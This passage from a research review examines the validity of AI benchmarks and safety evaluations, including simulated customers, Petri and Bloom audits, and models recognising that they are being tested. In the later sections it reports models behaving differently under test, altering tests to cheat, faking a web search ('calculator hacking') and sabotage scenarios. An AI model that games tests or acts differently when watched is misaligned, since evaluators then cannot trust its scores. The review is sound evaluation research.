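Seventy of the games have a single dominant demand. It is coordination in 39 of them, visual processing in 17, physical reasoning in six, planning in four, world-model learning in three, social reasoning in one and memory in none.

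The average memory rating is 0.20 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.72. If the final ratings are whole numbers, these figures imply that only 8 to 11 of the 100 games require any memory. Each of those games requires some other ability at least as much. For example, a model that gets lost in a maze with a limited view may have forgotten the route or misread the walls. AI GameStore therefore provides little evidence for the finding that models are weak at memory, though it may well be true. The evidence consists of about ten games in which failures have other possible explanations, and an outside correlation that isn't significant.

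The ten public games are a poor guide to the demands of the other 90. The public games have an average planning rating of 2.20, compared with 0.95 for all 100 games, which means the private games average about 0.81. The gap between the public games and the full set is about 3.5 standard errors, so a random sample of ten would almost never differ by this much. Memory demand is also higher in the public games, at 0.60 compared with 0.20 overall.

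Ying and colleagues call the public games a "high-fidelity proxy" because people found them about as fun and challenging as the full set, and models got similar scores. But six of the seven models scored lower on the public games, as expected if those games require more planning, though the intervals are wide. The models' rankings on the two sets correlate at 0.82, even though the full set includes the public games. The public games are good enough for trying out a harness, but a developer who used them to measure progress would probably overestimate how much an improvement in planning would raise the full score.

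### A map of 345,000 games

To compare the 100 games with games in general, the team used a language model to turn game descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They embedded descriptions of the 100 games and of about 345,000 titles from Steam and IGDB, an online game database. They then used t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together, to arrange all the games on a flat map.

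The 100 games are spread across much of the map. Their nearest neighbours come from 29 of the 31 genre families with at least 1,000 titles. However, narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes are under-represented.

The map rules out the worst case, in which all the games are variations on one theme. But every game has a nearest neighbour, even if the two are not much alike. The embeddings also reflect descriptions of the games, which may focus more on theme than on how a game plays. A two-minute game about running a farm could appear next to a farming simulation that takes 50 hours and requires planning across several seasons. All 100 games use a keyboard and last two minutes, and the map would not show either limit. Distances between far-apart regions mean little because t-SNE distorts them, which is partly why Ying and colleagues don't treat the map as proof of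 representativeness.

### What other benchmarks report

AI GameStore's evidence has gaps, but most benchmarks offer less. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Nearly a third used language models to produce at least some of their tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

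The review ends with a checklist of eight recommendations, which can also be applied to AI GameStore:

| Recommendation | AI GameStore |
|---|---|
| Define the ability and measure its parts separately | Seven defined abilities, but no games dominated by memory |
| Measure nothing else | A separate result for slow games, but no test of planning without vision |
| Sample tasks representatively | Popular games, but only short ones |
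| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | A comparison of ten rebuilt games with their originals |
| Prepare for contamination | 90 private games, but no measure of how much models know about the originals |
| Use statistics to compare models | 95% intervals for the overall scores |
| Analyse errors | Examples from one model, without counts |
| Justify construct validity | Six convergent correlations, but no discriminant ones |

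A benchmark can satisfy most of this list and still support only a narrow claim. The reviewers give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics but want more support before anyone treats its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

### Separating abilities from model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, uses a far larger sample to examine the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others. It analyzes the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, so size explains some of the tendency but far from all of it.

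Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of task scores, f is its level on each hidden ability, L records how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each task. In the standard version, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and larger models tended to score higher on it. In Kearns's version, the hidden abilities depend on model size and are related to scores by an S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The third mattered most for tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects that people swap.

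Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor mainly reflected model size. But a version in the same thesis that used the S-shaped curve without model size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). This suggests that the curve, not the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. Kearns's model also predicted 12 of 19 held-out tasks better than a rival method, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

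The approach is still useful for testing whether labels such as "planning" and "memory" correspond to separate patterns in the scores, but it needs far more than seven models. Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so an evaluator could use a general index instead of size, as in the partial correlation above.

### Measuring ability on a fixed scale

The abilities that factor analysis identifies can change whenever new models are added to the sample. *ADELE technical blog* argues for defining a moderate number of abilities in advance instead. The risk is that these abilities are natural categories for people but don't match how models' strengths group together.

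ADeLe, the system that the blog describes, inspired AI GameStore's rubrics. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, a different team from AAAWorld's, presented it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and two cover other features that make a question harder, such as length. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings were close to a consensus of five people.

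To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team groups questions by their level on that scale. They include a question only if none of its other demands is higher, so that failing a physics question because of its harder mathematics doesn't lower the model's score for knowledge of physics. The team then fits a curve to the success rates and takes the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. For Llama-3.1-405B, this level is 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

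Unlike an average, this number shouldn't depend much on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the benchmark repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The same method could make scores on AI GameStore's public and private games comparable despite the games' different planning demands, if the ratings are accurate and each level has enough games.

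ADeLe also shows that some benchmarks have misleading labels. One set of civil-service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish levels of skill. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that contradictory claims about whether AI can reason come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

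The strongest evidence for the scales is that they predict results on unfamiliar material. A predictor based on the ratings compared pairs of questions, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. It gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 81% of the time on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions reached 79% on the new kinds of task but, according to Zhou and colleagues, did much worse on the new benchmarks.

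Good prediction doesn't show that all 18 abilities are distinct. Six of the scales predict nearly as well as the full set, and the scale for forming new concepts correlates above 0.8 with two others. Some of the predictive power may therefore come from GPT-4o rating how hard a question is overall. ADeLe also doesn't yet provide evidence about games or simulated offices. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the first version of ADeLe uses only text, without tools or tasks for agents. Ying and colleagues list adapting it to sequences of decisions as future work.

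### Switching demands on and off

An evaluator who suspects that poor visual perception explains a model's low planning score can retest the model without requiring it to interpret images. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with six well-known video games and a harness whose modules can be switched on and off. The perception module gives the model a text description of the screen, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a similar design.

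An earlier version, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), reports that without these modules, 40% of runs by models that can process images failed to beat random play, and that with them, 86.7% of runs beat it. The table shows average scores over three runs in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes to marked squares, and 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles.

| Player | Sokoban | Sokoban with text description | 2048 | 2048 with memory |
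|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120.5 | 118.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 107.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 98.1 |
| Random play | 0 | – | 100.4 | – |

The clearest results come from Sokoban, where Gemini and o4-mini planned much better than their first scores suggested. Those scores had largely measured how well the models read the screen. The same experiment would suit AI GameStore's copy of Water Sort, in which GPT-5.2 sometimes described a half-full tube as empty. If a text list of each tube's contents raised its score sharply, the original score would be a poor measure of planning.

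The 2048 results are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues conclude that memory is essential in this game, but the whole board is always visible, so there is little to remember. The memory module raised GPT-4o and Llama from far below random play to about that level. Without the module, the models may have kept repeating a move that the board didn't allow, then stopped once they could see their previous moves. The module's lessons also come from o3, a stronger model, so the improvement may partly reflect o3's advice. Giving the models only their past moves would separate the effect of seeing those moves from the effect of the advice.

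Hu and colleagues also used eight models to compare game results with 20 other benchmarks. They predicted how the models would rank in each game from their strength in five areas, such as mathematics and coding. For four of the six games, the predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.83 to 0.93. These correlations are weak evidence, because an ordinary regression with five predictors and eight models would reach about 0.85 on random numbers. Hu and colleagues seem to have ruled out negative weights, which would lower that figure, but eight models are still far too few to fit five weights reliably.

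Their training experiment is more informative because it changes an ability directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simple Sokoban puzzles and tested it on other tasks. Its success rate on Blocksworld rose from 17.9% to 32.7% in a one-dimensional version and from 9.0% to 29.5% in a two-dimensional one. Its score on WebShop, a test of shopping on a simulated website, rose from 7.0 to 19.1. It didn't improve at school mathematics, where it already scored almost 90%, and it got worse at writing database queries. Discriminant validity requires gains on tasks that involve planning and none on tasks that don't, and these results roughly fit if online shopping counts as planning.

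But the model's success rate on a text version of Blocksworld stayed at about 64%. If Sokoban had taught it to plan, it should have improved there too. It may instead have learned to read positions in a grid, though that wouldn't explain the gain on WebShop. Training a second copy to answer questions about Sokoban boards, without choosing moves, would help decide between the two explanations. If that copy improved just as much on the one- and two-dimensional versions, the gains there would be evidence of better grid reading rather than better planning.

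## Whether behaviour in simulated workplaces and conversations carries over to real use

Orchard only has to require planning, but a simulated shop or office has to resemble a real one, because evaluators use it to predict how well a model will serve real customers, or whether it would deceive them. The prediction can be wrong even when the code and verifiers work perfectly, because the simulated people, tools and documents may differ from those the model will encounter in real use.

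### Simulated customers

τ-bench is a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for an online shop. An agent has to follow company policy and use tools to look up and change records, while a language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same but replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 participants, and three different people attempted each task. They also had 31 language models play the customer.

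The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models had trouble following the task instructions. The table compares GPT-4o with the human customers. The figures in the table are approximate because they come from matching words and patterns.

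| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a real customer may write only that they need help with a return. The agent has less to find out from simulated customers, so the test underrepresents the ability to deal with vague or impatient ones.

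Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

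Part of the surprise on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical artefact. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If tasks are chosen because the agent failed them five times, it will therefore tend to do better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. This can't explain the 39.0%, but that figure comes from only three tasks. Such gaps may also be partly noise. When Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people as the customer differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. The gap for GPT-5.1, a newer model, was 17.2 points, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer.

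Real customers also differ in ways that a single simulated customer can't represent. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

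It isn't clear how easily better instructions could make simulated customers more like real ones. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it act more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *UserProxyBench* (2026) instead measures whether the simulated customer keeps to its script. This matters because a customer who forgets to ask for the refund makes the task impossible, but a customer can follow the script exactly and still be unlike a person.

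Both studies tested only one agent with people, so they don't show whether testing with simulated customers ranks agents wrongly. If easy customers help every agent equally, the ranking stays the same. But an agent that is unusually good at questioning vague customers would lose that advantage with easy ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check the ranking.

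Participants' judgments of success also had little relation to the verifier's results. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the verifier marked as failed and in about 67% of those it marked as passed. The participants weren't necessarily right, since they were only playing a role, and a customer who can't see the database may leave happy even though the agent booked the wrong flight. Still, a τ-bench score is much better evidence that records are correct than that customers are satisfied.

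### Scenarios that test conduct

Tests of a model's conduct often simulate much more than the customer. An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. GPT-4 made up the results of tool calls, such as bank transfers, so that an agent could make dangerous mistakes without harming anyone. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could have happened in reality. This figure covers only failures that ToolEmu found, so it doesn't show how many real failures ToolEmu would miss.

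Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, works in a similar way. A researcher describes a situation in a short "seed instruction". An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the tool results, and a judge model scores the conversation for faults such as deception. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Petri is meant for exploring, while its companion Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom writes many scenarios around that behaviour, plays them out and scores each from 1 to 10.

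Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (95% interval roughly 0.75 to 0.92). They had refined the judge's instructions partly by using this model's mistakes, which may have improved its agreement. They also gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

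These results are good evidence that Bloom detects a behaviour when it occurs in a conversation, but they provide little evidence of how often it would occur in real use. Even within Bloom, the rate depends on which model plays the user. For one of the planted habits, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points with other models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly warns that absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

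A judge model can also flag misconduct where there is none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. The judge flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for doing the task in a less than ideal way.

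### Responding to the test instead of the situation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model that does a company's accounts would report fraud. In the generated test, the first folder the model opens contains a signed confession, the dates contradict one another and the manager writes like a textbook. Even if the model treats the scenario as real, its decision is easier than it would be in a real company, where the evidence would be ambiguous. If it treats the scenario as a probable test, it may do what the testers seem to want, or take less care because nobody can get hurt. The score then partly measures the model's reaction to being tested, which is a form of construct-irrelevant variance.

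A simple formula shows the effect:

observed rate = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂

A model's observed rate of misconduct is an average of its rate when it treats the situation as a test and its rate when it believes the situation is real, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose model A misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, its observed rate is 2.8%. Model B never suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time, so it looks worse than A although it would behave better in real use.

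Models can often recognise a test when asked whether they are looking at one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two apart, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. But many of the tests were short questions and many of the real conversations were coding sessions, which are easy to tell apart. The results also depended on the wording of the question and on which model had taken part in the real conversations. A simulated workplace generated by a language model could be easier or harder to recognise as a test than the conversations in this study.

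Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI got a more extreme result with standard tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations, and it labelled 99% to 100% of runs from each kind of test as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements.

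A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. After mentioning the possibility, many of the models carried on as if the situation were real. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones, though such a difference need not affect a model's behaviour.

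The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from several experiments cited by Li and colleagues. When researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising a test, its safety-related behaviour changed. The size of the effect in ordinary tests probably varies a good deal between models and scenarios.

### More realistic settings

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a scenario may look like a test. The environment may be unconvincing, for example because the tools return implausible results, or the task may be one that a model would rarely meet. They rebuilt Petri's environment to imitate Claude Code and used ordinary tasks summarised from their own staff's use. Even the best model could then tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they ran the sabotage scenarios in the same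 environment, models could still tell that the sessions were simulated. The models often pointed to the high stakes, which an evaluator can't remove without changing what the test is about.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code. They showed a judge model pairs of conversations, one from a test and one from real use, and counted how often it mistook the test for the real one. Williams and colleagues did something similar for simulated tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The two studies used different judges and material, so their figures can be compared only within each study.

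| Study | Simulation | Taken for real (50% = indistinguishable) |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Coding task with an impossible requirement | 4.6% |
| | The same, with real materials | 32.8% |
| | Threat of shutdown, with real materials | Near 0% |
| | Threat of shutdown, rewritten in more detail | 15.0% |
| | The rewritten version, with real materials | 19.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | Tool results made up by a model | 11.6% |
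| | The same, with the real code, past tool results and read-only access to services | 49.5% |

Real materials helped most when the task was ordinary. In the impossible coding task, the model could cheat by altering the tests it had to pass, and Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of cheating as realism rose. This is weak evidence that realism doesn't matter, because even the improved version's realism was well short of 50% and the model may have recognised both versions as evaluations. Better opening messages alone seem to do little to make simulated chats more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

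Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves, and Anthropic revised the seed instructions. Together these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the planted evidence now appeared later and among routine material, and several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often, apparently in part because they no longer noticed the opportunities. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the models had become more restrained. Counting separately the runs in which the model never opened the relevant file would help avoid this mistake. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that, according to Anthropic, runs tests with the model's real system prompt and harness.

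Copying real websites is another way to make a setting more realistic. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* used a coding agent to rebuild 149 sites from screenshots, at an average of $3.60 each, and a language model to write 7,400 tasks. Four graduate students checked a small sample and rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5. They found that 90% of the tasks could be carried out but only 76% of the verifiers were correct, so sites that look realistic can still have the kinds of fault found in other generated websites. Many of the wrong verdicts came from resetting the database and were easy to fix. The coding agent also failed on 39 of 136 sites, and sites that depend on video or documents are harder to copy, which makes the set of successful copies less representative.

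The copies were built for training, and two small models that practised on them improved from 13% to 20% and from 11% to 25% on tasks from live websites that they hadn't trained on. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the copies are good tests. To check that, an evaluator would have to run several agents on both the copies and the originals and see whether the scores agree.

### When another model rates the realism

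Most of these realism figures are a language model's judgements, which can be wrong. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. When it compared real conversations with one another, it tended to rate the harmful ones least realistic. A low rating may therefore mean only that a situation is unusual. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so the rating also depends on which model does the judging.

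A high rating may mean either that the simulation is good or that the judge isn't skilled enough to see its faults, which a later model may notice. If the evaluator keeps revising scenarios until the judge approves, the remaining faults will be the ones this judge can't see. A model could also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody working on such measurements has tested for this.

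Models also judge human-likeness poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. A judge like this might well approve of the polite, talkative customers who made τ-bench too easy. People should rate at least a sample, although the comparison of AI GameStore's copies with short clips of the originals showed that human ratings have limits too.

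### Predictions that real use can prove wrong

Williams and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by starting from real conversations. They take a past ChatGPT conversation, with identifying details removed, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team uses the results to forecast how often each kind will occur in real use. After release, the team grades the model's real replies the same way to check the forecast. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

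The simulation's forecasts were good at predicting large changes. When the frequency of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. The forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, they were closer than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and were no more accurate on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

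The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Comparing the forecast with real use revealed the size of this error, which a realism rating would not have done.

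This check can miss errors because the same grader scores both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader overlooks a kind of deception, it will overlook it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. Most evaluators also lack access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders can still learn something from public chats.

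Past conversations are least useful for studying rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Petri can deliberately create situations where such a failure might occur, but models most easily recognise these scenarios as tests, and there are few real cases to compare them with.
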